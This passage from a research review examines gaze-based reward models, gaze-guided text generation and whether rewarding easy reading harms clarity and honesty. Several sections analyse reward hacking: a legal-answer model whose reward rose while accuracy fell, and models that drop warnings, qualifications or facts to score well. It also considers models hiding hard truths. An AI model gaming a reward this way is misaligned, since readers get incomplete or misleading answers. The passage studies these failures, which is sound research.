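A more direct test would compare how people read machine-written text with how much they like it. *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2024) provides suitable eye-tracking data from 107 native English speakers, who each read 42 short texts, including stories, poems and news articles. Three language models had written the texts using five decoding methods, but the readers did not know that a machine had written them. After each text, they rated how difficult and how engaging it was. Researchers can use these data to check whether the texts people read fastest are also the most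 engaging, and whether this differs between poems and summaries.

EMTeC is less suitable for studying the dullest text. Bolliger and colleagues left out a prompt if any version of the text repeated the prompt or gave a one-word answer. Average surprisal in the remaining texts ranged only from 3.9 for greedy search to 4.1 for sampling. At a few milliseconds per bit, this gap should barely affect reading time.

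### Needlessly long words

Besides making text more predictable, writers can make it easier by choosing simpler words. Daniel Oppenheimer tested how this affects readers' opinion of the writer in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). In three of the paper's five experiments, people read easier and harder versions of the same kind of text. Some of the harder versions replaced ordinary words with longer synonyms. People judged the writers of the harder versions to be less intelligent, although many students say they use complex words to seem more intelligent.

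Long synonyms may also fit the context badly, so readers could have been reacting to poor word choice rather than to effort. A fourth experiment avoided this problem by changing only the font. People again judged the writer less intelligent when the text was hard to read. But when the difficulty had an obvious outside cause, such as poor printing, readers overcorrected and judged the writer more favourably.

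Readers may therefore dislike effort mainly when they think the writer has caused it for no good reason. They might not judge an article on bond markets as harshly for using "collateral" as for using "utilise" instead of "use", because the subject requires "collateral". Oppenheimer measured opinions about writers, which may differ from preferences between texts. Ease of reading may also affect whether readers believe a text, which is a separate question from whether they like it.

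### Eye movements on preferred and rejected answers

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues looked for a link between effort and preference in OASST-ETC, the eye-tracking dataset mentioned earlier. They took 360 prompts from OASST1, a public collection of conversations, and chose two strongly contrasting responses to each. The pairs therefore probably differed more in quality than two typical responses from one chatbot would. Volunteers wrote the OASST1 conversations, including the assistant's side, although the paper describes the responses as the work of language models.

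The researchers used data from 24 people, all with at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English. Each person received 45 prompts and could skip up to 15 if they didn't know enough about the subject. For each of the other 30, they read and rated one response, then read and rated the other, and finally chose the one they preferred. The responses averaged 58 words. Three people received each set of prompts, and the researchers averaged their reading times.

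Readers spent more time per word on the rejected responses. The table gives the difference in standard deviations, and a positive number means the rejected response had longer times or more fixations. "Agreed pairs" are the 107 of the 326 analyzed pairs for which all three readers made the same choice. "Synthetic" columns use a gaze model's predictions instead of recordings.

| Measure per word | Readers, all pairs | Readers, agreed pairs | Synthetic, all pairs | Synthetic, agreed pairs |
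|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the rejected response would have the longer total reading time per word in about 58% of pairs, so guessing the preferred response from this measure alone would be wrong about 42% of the time.

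Length was a much better clue. The preferred responses were longer by 3.37 standard deviations. That figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the researchers calculated it from each participant's averages and not from individual pairs. Averaging over 30 pairs shrinks the random variation by a factor of about √30, or 5.5, so the difference for a single pair was probably about 0.6 standard deviations. On that estimate, the longer response was preferred roughly 73% of the time.

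The preferred responses took slightly less effort per word, but they were so much longer that readers probably spent more time on them in total. This fits a preference for responses that explain more and read smoothly, but not a preference for reading as little as possible.

The gaze data and the preference labels also came from different people. The researchers classified responses as preferred or rejected by the original OASST1 labels, not by the tracked readers' own choices, because developers would use those labels to train a model. If a reader liked the response that OASST1's volunteers had ranked lower, the reader's gaze on it still counted as gaze on a rejected response. Such disagreements may have weakened the link between gaze and preference. The differences were slightly larger in the agreed pairs, which is consistent with this, although the labels for those pairs also came from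 OASST1.

### Why rejected answers might take longer per word

Word length can't explain the result. Readers spend longer on long words, but the preferred responses had longer words on average. If word length had been the main influence, readers would have read the preferred responses more slowly.

Readers may have slowed down at mistakes in the rejected responses. Volunteers' writing contains typing errors, such as "Wikipeda" in one of the responses the researchers show. In the experiments on repeated and mismatched words, readers slowed down a lot at errors they noticed. If a rejected response was off topic, readers may also have gone back to check whether they had missed something. In either case, the extra effort would result from a fault that people had other reasons to dislike.

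Response length could also affect the averages. People may read carefully at first and then speed up once they have seen enough to judge a response. A long response would then have a lower average time per word than a short one, even if their openings took the same effort to read. To rule this out, researchers could compare only the first 30 words of each response, or compare pairs of responses of equal length.

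Finally, the readers were judging the responses, which may have changed how they read. Someone looking for a reason to reject an answer may pause at a doubtful claim that another reader would pass over. The effect can even reverse when people make a different kind of choice. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, showed 30 people pairs of AI-generated images side by side. On average, people looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds, and they went back to the chosen image more often.

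In the last second before a decision, people looked increasingly at the image they were about to choose, reaching about 80% of the time by the moment of decision. Longer gaze was therefore partly a result of the choice. This effect has less opportunity to occur when people read one response at a time, and looking at a picture involves different work from reading a sentence. Still, a program that treated long gaze as a sign of dislike would wrongly conclude that people disliked the images they chose.

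In the image study, people switched their gaze between images 0.38 times per second when they had low confidence in their choice and 0.31 times when they had high confidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues could distinguish high-confidence choices from the rest 66% of the time by counting these switches. Developers could perhaps use gaze to give less weight to low-confidence choices when they train a reward model, without assuming that easy text is better.

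### How GazeReward works

Recording the gaze of everyone who compares responses would be expensive, so researchers have tried predicting it. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, introduced GazeReward, a reward model that receives synthetic gaze along with the text. It works as follows:

1. A gaze model reads in a prompt and a response and predicts reading measures for each token, such as total reading time. Its training data came from people who read other texts, such as novels and newspaper articles.
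2. A small neural network turns the predictions into lists of numbers of the same length as those the reward model uses to represent tokens.
3. The reward model receives the gaze numbers in one of two ways. In GazeConcat, they come before the text as a separate block. In GazeAdd, the program adds each token's gaze numbers to its text numbers.
4. The reward model scores the response and learns from people's choices in the usual way. The small network learns along with it, but the gaze model does not change.

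The training rule does not specify that a short reading time is good. If people tend to prefer responses with long predicted reading times on certain nouns, the reward model can learn to score those responses higher.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used three language models to build reward models, which they trained on about 6,600 comparisons from OASST1 and, separately, on about 5,900 from HelpSteer2, a collection of responses rated for helpfulness. They compared each reward model that used gaze data with a text-only version trained on the same comparisons. They also tested the OASST1 models on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The table shows how often each reward model scored the preferred response higher, with and without gaze data. The figures with gaze data come from the best of several ways of adding it.

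| Starting model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

The paper reports these gains as percentages of the baseline, which makes them look larger. For example, it reports the rise from 65.5% to 71.5%, which is 6 percentage points, as 9.2%. The gains are still substantial, and nearly all the tested combinations of gaze measures and models beat the text-only versions.

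The text-only versions were weak, however, so any extra information had more room to improve them. On HelpSteer2 they scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and on RewardBench two of the three scored below it. The test sets are also small. With 416 pairs in the OASST1 test, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of pairs alone.

A rule that always chose the longer response might have done as well as GazeReward on OASST1. It would be right about 73% of the time, according to a rough estimate from OASST-ETC, compared with 71.5% for the best version of GazeReward. The two studies used different selections of pairs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a text-only reward model with 66% accuracy had probably not made full use of simple clues such as length, and the gaze input may have made those clues easier to find.

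### From reward models to training

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it helps train a better language model. Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, tested this in two ways. They used GazeReward to train language models, and they also tried a method called GazeDistrib, which keeps an ordinary reward model but divides its score among the tokens of a response. A token's share of the score depends on its predicted total reading time:

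reward for a token = R × exp(its predicted time) / sum of exp(predicted time) over all tokens

Here R is the reward for the whole response. Suppose R is 1 and the response has three tokens, with predicted times of 0, 1 and 2 in the gaze model's units. The tokens receive about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If R is −1 instead, the token with the longest predicted time receives most of the penalty.

GazeDistrib therefore treats long reading times as a sign that a word matters to the judgement. A good response earns the same total reward however long its words take to read. In practice, the method gives most weight to verbs and nouns and very little to words such as "the".

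Both gaze methods made training faster. One language model converged in about 41 training steps without gaze, 28 with GazeReward and 22 with GazeDistrib. Another took 53 steps without gaze and about 30 with either method. Final quality was similar in all cases, but Galliamov and colleagues measured quality with a separate reward model that matched people's choices about 69% of the time, so the experiment does not show whether readers would notice a difference.

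The faster training may not depend on gaze. Chan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that training speeds up when the reward is divided among tokens according to the reward model's own attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on each token. Galliamov's team compared their methods with ordinary training but not with Chan's. A rule that gave more reward to nouns and verbs might have worked as well as GazeDistrib.

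Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, used gaze data in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They added a penalty for differences between the model's internal representation of a sentence and a representation based on readers' eye movements. They tried both recorded and synthetic gaze, and the model became better at judging whether sentences were grammatical. It makes sense to look for a benefit in grammar, because readers often go back when they notice a grammatical error. But recognising an ungrammatical sentence is a much narrower task than choosing the better of two essays.

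### Spreading gaze over neighbouring words

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends GazeReward to account for how much text readers can see at once. English readers take in useful information from about 3–4 letters to the left of where they are looking and 14–15 to the right. GazeReward assigns all the predicted time to the token the reader would be looking at. The new version spreads some of it to neighbouring tokens, using a bell-shaped curve that can be wider on one side than the other.

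The reward model learns the two widths during training. In the most accurate version on OASST1, they averaged 0.80 tokens on the left and 3.47 on the right. With those widths, the first token to the right receives 96% as much of the time as the token at the centre, the fourth to the right receives 51%, and the first to the left receives 46%.

Accuracy on OASST1 rose from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setting and from 69.2% to 74.8% in another. Adding the gaze numbers to the text numbers, as in GazeAdd, raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. The method also raised accuracy from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback, another collection of rated responses.

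All these comparisons used GazeReward without spreading as the baseline, so the gain of 6.3 percentage points is over a model that already combined gaze with text. The original text-only baselines on OASST1 were about 66%, which suggests a total gain over text alone of roughly 9 points. This estimate is rough because the experiments had different limits on text length.

The new version's resemblance to human vision probably doesn't explain why it works. Lee and colleagues tested a curve with the same width on both sides, and it reached 74.2%, almost the same as the 74.8% of the uneven curve, although human readers see much more on the right. On HelpSteer2, the learned curve was wider on the left. A fixed curve with a humanlike shape reached only 71.5%.

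The benefit may come mostly from smoothing. A gaze model's prediction for a single token can be badly wrong, and averaging over several tokens reduces the effect of such errors. Lee and colleagues suggest this as a reason why accuracy varied less across repeated training runs. Smoothing also obscures which word a reader would find hard. If accuracy rises when that detail is lost, the reward model is probably using a broad pattern across the passage rather than reacting to individual hard words.

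### What synthetic gaze can add

Synthetic gaze tells the reward model nothing about the people who compared the responses, because the gaze model computes it entirely from the text. In terms of probability:

P(preferred | text, synthetic gaze) = P(preferred | text)

The synthetic gaze is identical for two people who read the same response, even if one gets lost halfway through. It also can't show that someone noticed a false date, unless the date is unusual enough for a program to detect from the text alone.

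This equation describes what an ideal predictor could do. Real reward models have limited data and training, so a gaze model's output can still help them. It can highlight rare words or unusual phrasing that a reward model would otherwise need many more examples to learn about. The gaze model was also trained on real readers' eye movements, so it may add general knowledge about reading that a small set of comparisons doesn't contain.

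If that explanation is right, the gains should shrink as reward models get larger and train on more data, since they can then learn the same things from the text. GazeReward used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and only a few thousand comparisons. A good test of whether gaze matters would be to replace the predicted reading times with each word's length and frequency and keep the rest of the program the same. If accuracy stayed as high, the improvement would not depend on modelling human reading.

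The OASST-ETC results give another reason for doubt. One of the two gaze models in GazeReward is the same kind of model that produced the synthetic columns in the table above. For the agreed pairs, real readers' total reading time differed by 0.26 standard deviations between preferred and rejected responses, but the predicted times differed by only 0.09. The first-fixation predictions came much closer to the real difference, but the model captured little of the extra rereading that rejected responses seem to cause. GazeReward improved accuracy anyway. The GazeReward paper acknowledges that the gaze models had little training data, none of it from people comparing responses.

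Even perfect gaze predictions would not show whether readers prefer text that takes less effort, because reading times can help predict preferences whether longer times count for or against a response. The direction can also vary by word. For example, a long reading time may count against a response when it falls on a clumsy phrase, but in its favour when it falls on a precise technical term. Systems that steer a model's writing towards short predicted reading times are built on the assumption that easier text is better, but GazeReward is not.

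Researchers could test whether a gaze-based reward model gives easier text a higher score by lowering a response's predicted reading times without changing its text. If the score rose, the model would be rewarding ease in that response. To find out whether readers prefer easier text, researchers would have to give people two versions with the same information and about the same length, measure how much effort each takes to read, and ask which one they would rather read.

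## What happens to clarity and difficulty when a model is rewarded for easy reading?

When researchers steered a language model towards words that people read quickly, its stories became slightly easier to read, mostly because it used shorter and more familiar words. Those stories contained no facts that a reader needed, so the result doesn't show whether easier wording loses information. Another team rewarded a model for using easy vocabulary when rewriting encyclopedia articles, and the articles lost much of their original meaning unless the model was also rewarded for preserving it.

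### Steering a model with predicted reading times

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, left the language model itself unchanged and altered how it chose words. They paired Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, with a gaze model that predicts first-pass reading time. Reward models with gaze inputs can learn to favour either long or short reading times, but here the user decides which to favour. The program works as follows:

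1. The language model proposes ways to continue the text, each with a log probability.
2. The gaze model predicts the first-pass time of each word in the eight most probable versions and adds up the predictions for each version.
3. The program multiplies each sum by a number that the user has chosen, called the gaze weight, and adds the result to the log probability.
4. It keeps the versions with the highest totals and repeats the process for the next token.

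total score = log probability + gaze weight × predicted first-pass time

A negative weight favours words that people read quickly, and a positive weight favours slower ones. As a made-up example, suppose the model has written "Her aunt was a" and is choosing between "famous" and "renowned". "Famous" has a log probability of −1.2 and a gaze score of 0.1, compared with −1.0 and 0.6 for "renowned". Gaze scores are in standard deviations above the average word.

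| Gaze weight | Total for "famous" | Total for "renowned" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.2 − 0.2 = −1.4 | −1.0 − 1.2 = −2.2 | famous |
| 0 | −1.2 | −1.0 | renowned |
| +2 | −1.2 + 0.2 = −1.0 | −1.0 + 1.2 = 0.2 | renowned |

The language model slightly prefers "renowned", but "famous" wins at any weight below −0.4.

The weight determines how much probability the program will trade for a word that is quicker to read. With natural logarithms, a weight of −2 lets a word that is one standard deviation quicker outscore one that is about seven times more probable (e² ≈ 7.4), and a weight of −5 lets it outscore one that is almost 150 times more probable. This helps explain why text sometimes became very repetitive at weights beyond ±3, where the gaze model's scores can outweigh the language model's probabilities.

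Säuberli and colleagues trained the gaze model, a small version of GPT-2, on EMTeC, Bolliger and colleagues' recordings of people reading machine-written texts. It explained 35.5% of the variance in first-pass times on new texts. A simple formula using only word length and frequency explained 31.4%, so the gaze model added little.

Säuberli's team also tried go-past time, which includes rereading, but the gaze model predicted it much less well. A penalty on first-pass time would do little to discourage garden-path sentences, because they slow readers mainly by making them reread.

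### How people read the stories

The researchers generated 18 stories from six prompts, one per prompt at each weight (−2, 0 and +2). Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers of English each read six stories, two at each weight, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The table shows how the weight affected average first-pass time per word. The last two rows account for word length and familiarity (the share of native speakers who know a word).

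| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average at weight 0 | 90.1 ms | 129.9 ms |
| Change at −2 | −11.4 ms | −13.4 ms |
| Change at +2 | +30.3 ms | +47.7 ms |
| Change at −2, accounting for length and familiarity | −0.7 ms (not significant) | +0.1 ms (not significant) |
| Change at +2, accounting for length and familiarity | −0.1 ms (not significant) | +8.1 ms |

The averages are far shorter than a typical fixation, probably because skipped words count as zero. For native speakers, a weight of −2 reduced first-pass time by about 13%, while +2 increased it by about 34%. Säuberli and colleagues point out that a text can be made harder without limit, but not easier.

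Word length and familiarity explained the whole effect in native speakers, so a developer might get the same benefit without a gaze model by favouring short, well-known words. The remaining 8.1 ms in non-native speakers may come from words they had never learned, since the familiarity scores describe what native speakers know.

Readers also rated each story on a four-point scale. Both groups rated the stories as more difficult as the gaze weight increased. The rise was sharpest at +2 among non-native speakers, who also found those stories less natural. Ratings of interest barely changed.

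One prompt asked for a story about someone who always comes second. Without gaze guidance, the story began "Emily had always been the bridesmaid, never the bride." At −2 it began "For as long as she could remember, Emma had come in second place." The plainer opening would be easier for someone who doesn't know the saying about bridesmaids, but it loses a figure of speech. At +2 the heroine became "the perpetual runner-up", and at +5 the story contained a very long chain of hyphenated words about nearly coming second.

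Guided stories had higher surprisal than unguided ones, even at −2, at least as Llama measured it. People still read the −2 stories faster, apparently because shorter and more familiar words sped up reading more than the higher surprisal slowed it.

The study is small, and its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The analysis allows for differences in speed between readers but not for differences between stories, and there were only six stories at each weight.

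Säuberli and colleagues conclude that the method controls reading ease without harming the quality of the text, but they base this conclusion on ratings of naturalness and interest. Readers answered only one multiple-choice question per story, to check that they were paying attention, and got 94.4% right. The study therefore can't show whether people understood the easier stories better, or whether the same method would make an explanation of a tax rule less accurate.

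### Time per word, per answer or per fact

What a model learns from a reward for short reading times depends on what the time is divided by. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how to take a new medicine, and there are five facts to know: the dose, how often to take it, that it should go with food, that alcohol is dangerous with it, and when to call a doctor. Here are three made-up answers:

| Answer | Words | Time per word | Facts | Total time | Time per fact |
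|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 250 ms | 5 | 10.0 s | 2.0 s |
| B | 100 | 215 ms | 5 | 21.5 s | 4.3 s |
| C | 20 | 220 ms | 2 | 4.4 s | 2.2 s |

If developers reward low reading time per word, B scores best, although it takes more than twice as long as A to read and conveys the same facts. If they reward low total reading time, C scores best because it leaves out three facts, perhaps including the warning about alcohol. A scores best only if they reward low reading time per fact.

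Padding lowers the average reading time per word because filler is quick to read. Adding ten filler words at 150 ms each to A would reduce its average from 250 to 230 ms per word but add 1.5 seconds to its total reading time. A reward for low total time would discourage padding, but the surest way for a model to earn it would be to leave out content.

Time per fact is a better measure, but a model could exploit it too by adding true but useless facts. One such fact that takes one second to read would lower A's average from 2.0 to about 1.8 seconds. Someone also has to decide what counts as a fact and check that it is correct. Comparing only answers that contain the same required facts is simpler, because the answer with the shortest total time also has the shortest time per fact.

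Säuberli's gaze score adds up the predictions for all the words, but it works more like time per token, because at each step the program compares partial texts with the same number of tokens. The gaze model also gives words that are read faster than average a score below zero, which a negative weight turns into a bonus. The score therefore does little to favor short texts, and the stories tended to have more words at lower weights.

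### When the score rises and the writing gets worse

Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising a model's reward after the quality the reward is supposed to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the gap between reward and true quality grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

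A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates how this can happen. In the following version, the ease scores and the descriptions of the answers are made up, while the other starting numbers come from the paper. A model gives one of three answers to a question:

- A clear, complete answer, 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9.
- A complete but wordy answer, 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.6.
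- A very easy answer with no warnings, 2% of the time, with a true quality of 0.4.

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% ease. The answer with no warnings has an ease score of 1 and the others have 0, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training changes how often the model gives each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / λ)

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

| Optimisation | Clear answer | Answer with no warnings | Average reward | Average true quality |
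|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 75% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Before training, the reward seems to work well because it ranks the clear answer above the wordy one, and these two answers make up 98% of what the model writes. Mild optimisation improves quality by replacing the wordy answer with the clear one, but strong optimisation makes the rare, bad answer common.

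*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model for legal questions whose reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The reward was not for easy reading, and the writing became harder to read, but the cause was similar: the model could score well by changing its style without getting the law right.

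An imperfect reward does not necessarily make a model's answers worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so the answer with the highest reward is still the best one. Errors in the reward matter when they favour something the model can learn to do more often. A reward for low total reading time has errors of this kind, because the model can always shorten an answer by leaving out its warnings.

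*Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on training for ease. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese for language learners. They rewarded it mainly for easy vocabulary, measured as the share of content words at or below the learner's level. It also earned rewards when a second program classified each original sentence and its rewrite as implying each other, and when a larger language model rated the rewrite as natural and coherent. The researchers then repeated the training without some of these rewards. All scores are out of 100.

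| Rewards during training | Easy vocabulary | Meaning preserved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| Vocabulary, meaning and coherence | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Vocabulary and coherence | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Vocabulary and meaning | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Without the reward for meaning, the vocabulary became easier but the rewrites preserved less meaning than those of the untrained model. Coherence stayed at 83.1, so a reader without the original would have had little sign that anything was missing. Without the reward for coherence, the vocabulary became easier still, but the writing was often unnatural.

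With all three rewards, the model preserved more meaning than before training, so easier vocabulary does not require sacrificing meaning. To discourage shortening, Jeong and colleagues gave no reward for meaning to rewrites with fewer sentences than the original.

Some rewrites still lost meaning. One for beginners said that the astronaut Judith Resnik died in the "Space Shuttle Challenger problem", where the original had "disaster". The check on meaning would have trouble preventing this, because a rewritten sentence earns half its points just for being implied by the original, and a disaster is a problem. Programs produced all these scores, and Jeong and colleagues say that the benefit to learners still needs long-term testing with people.

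Developers can also collect new human judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### What simplified text loses

Models can lose information when they simplify text, even if they haven't been trained to reduce reading time. In Trienes, Joseph and colleagues' *InfoLossQA* (2024), GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of medical trials, and language experts wrote questions about information that a patient might want but could no longer find. For 74% of the 1,000 questions, the simplified text still mentioned the subject but was too vague. For the other 26%, it omitted the information.

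For example, one abstract reported that an exercise improved the function of the main artery in the arm. The simplified version reported improved "arm function", which a reader could easily take to mean a stronger arm. The simplified wording is easier to read, so a reward for easy reading would favour it.

About 42% of the questions were about the trials' methods, and only 3.5% were about the conclusions. A patient may not need most of the methods, but some details, such as how many people took part, affect how much to trust the conclusion.

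Readers new to a subject may prefer a simplified text without noticing what it has lost. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed summaries of computer science papers to readers from other scientific fields. In 73 of 92 comparisons, the readers found GPT-4o mini's simplified version easier to understand than the original. But the model had changed "latent variables" to "hidden elements", which a reader who wanted to learn more would struggle to look up.

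Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries, with instructions to keep technical terms where accuracy required them and to preserve the strength of each claim. In one summary, they changed "computer-based dictionary" back to "computational lexicon". The edited summaries averaged grade 13.0 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, compared with 12.1 for the simplified ones. A reward for lower grades would have steered the model away from the experts' corrections.

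*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) reports a similar conflict in summaries of health records, where rules to keep the summaries faithful to the records substantially raised their reading grade. The formulas behind that grade can still miss the difficulty of short technical words such as "ptosis" (a drooping eyelid).

A model rewarded for easy reading can also drop qualifications. Suppose a trial found that "half of the 40 patients slept better". The summary "the drug improves sleep" is shorter and has simpler grammar, but it omits that only 40 people took part and that half of them didn't sleep better.

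Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They counted a claim as broad if it dropped quantities, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The odds that a summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models as for human experts summarising the same articles. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' summaries would have.

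Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad claims more likely. But summaries by the Claude models did not contain significantly more broad claims than the original abstracts, so the problem is not inevitable. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, *Generics in science communication* (2026) gives some sign that the tendency has continued. It found that ChatGPT-5 preferred unqualified generalisations for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them.

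Making text easier to read does not always make it less complete. *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients’ Questions* asked eye specialists to rate leaflets that three chatbots had written about rare retinal conditions. Leaflets written for 12-year-olds were not significantly less complete than those with no specified reading level. But the omission the specialists noticed most often in the easier leaflets was advice about long-term check-ups, which these patients may well need.

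### Rewarding long attention

Some companies reward longer reading times. *Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024) describes a search engine that aims to show posts people spend more than a set number of seconds on. The designers chose time spent over likes and comments because people hesitate to respond to posts by strangers.

The effect of rewarding long reading times depends just as much on whether time is measured in total, per word or per fact. Of the three answers about the medicine, B has the longest total time and the longest time per fact, so rewarding either measure would encourage padding. A has the longest time per word, but a model could increase that by using obscure words.

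When a program favours words that take longer to read, its stories can become harder but no more interesting, as Säuberli's did at +2.

Time spent may also reflect the audience more than the text. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) tested whether models could tell from captions which of two videos a person had watched for longer. Models given no information about the viewer were right at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the viewer's recent watch history raised one model's accuracy by about six points. The paper also warns that a model trained to predict clicks could be used to write clickbait, since clicks don't measure whether readers benefit.

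A second measure can offset some of these problems. LinkedIn also tracks how many of the top ten posts a GPT model rates as well written and relevant to the search. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) uses one program to steer a model towards engaging headlines and another to penalise clickbait. As in gaze-guided generation, these programs influence the choice of words as the model writes. A reward for easy reading could likewise include a penalty for missing facts.

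### The case for a modest penalty

The best argument for rewarding ease is that much useful writing is too hard for the people who need it, and simplifying it helps them. In the largest test, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, versions simplified by Google's Gemini, or both (*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*). People who read the simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. For medical research papers, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The overall gain was about the same when people answered without the text in view.

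Guidroz and colleagues tried to simplify texts without changing their content. One program scored how readable each simplified text was from 1 to 10, and another checked for missing, added or distorted claims. They used both scores to improve the instructions to Gemini over 824 rounds. The published formula was fairly lenient on errors, since one extra point of readability could make up for five missing claims. But the researchers chose the final instructions by hand, and the test with readers shows the result was useful.

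The three published examples with the largest gains are all longer than the originals. They keep terms such as "fibrosis" and explain them immediately, in this case as scarring. A penalty on total reading time could have discouraged these explanations, even though they probably helped.

Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, combined 38 studies and found that patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 4.04 out of 5 for simplified radiology reports and 2.16 for the originals. About 7% of simplified reports contained an error, and about 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though only two studies measured clinically significant errors. That risk may be acceptable for a patient who could not follow the original at all, if a doctor checks the simplified report.

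These ratings don't show that patients understood more. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which people rated human-written and machine-written health summaries similarly but understood the human-written ones better. In Chan's own study, 50 people understood health research better from summaries a model had tailored to their questions than from standard summaries by experts. However, they had discussed the research with a chatbot before reading the tailored summaries, which could explain some of the gain. Tailoring also increased the risk of false statements and of reinforcing readers' biases.

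The argument is stronger for non-native speakers, who saved more time per word than native speakers in OneStop and generally understand a text better when it is simplified. Jeong and colleagues cite research suggesting that learners need to know 95–98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. Someone who knows only 90% meets an unknown word about once a line.

Asking a model for easy text may not make the text easy enough for beginners. When Jeong's team asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite English articles using only beginners' vocabulary, just 45% of the content words in its rewrites were at that level, up from about 20% in the originals. Rewarding a model for easy vocabulary could therefore help.

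Neither Säuberli's study nor Guidroz's tested the people who might benefit most. Säuberli's non-native readers were all at the two highest levels of the European scale for language learners. This may be why the weight of −2 saved them only 2 ms more per word than it saved native speakers. Guidroz and colleagues excluded people who were not native speakers and did not use English as their main language.

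The best weight on reading difficulty probably also depends on the reader. A learner may need both shorter words and extra explanations, while a specialist may prefer the technical term alone. Some effort also helps people learn. A developer could start with a small negative weight, reject any version that omits a required fact or qualification, and test several weights on the intended readers. The test should measure comprehension as well as reading speed, because a larger penalty is only worthwhile if it helps readers understand more or saves them time without reducing their comprehension.

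## What would such a reward do to honesty?

Training a language model with a reward for easy reading would do little to prevent falsehoods that readers can't detect, and could make the model avoid truths that surprise readers or take longer to state. No published experiment seems to have trained a model to reduce reading effort and then measured its honesty. Lopez-Cardona et al. and Lee et al. tested only how well their gaze-based reward models predicted people's choices. We therefore have to infer the likely effects from research on how readers react to errors and on models trained with other rewards.

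Like the misprinted leaflet, an answer can be inaccurate without being dishonest. A model is dishonest, in the sense used here, if it contradicts the information it has or hides that it has none.

### Errors that readers miss

Readers hardly slow down at most of the errors they miss, so a penalty on reading effort falls mainly on the errors they notice. In the earlier example of a bridge that opened in 1934, suppose that noticing a wrong date adds 700 ms to reading time, and that 60% of readers would notice "1391" but only 1% would notice "1931".

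| Date in the answer | Readers who notice an error | Average added time |
|---|---|---|
| 1391 | 60% | 420 ms |
| 1931 | 1% | 7 ms |
| 1934 (correct) | 0% | 0 ms |

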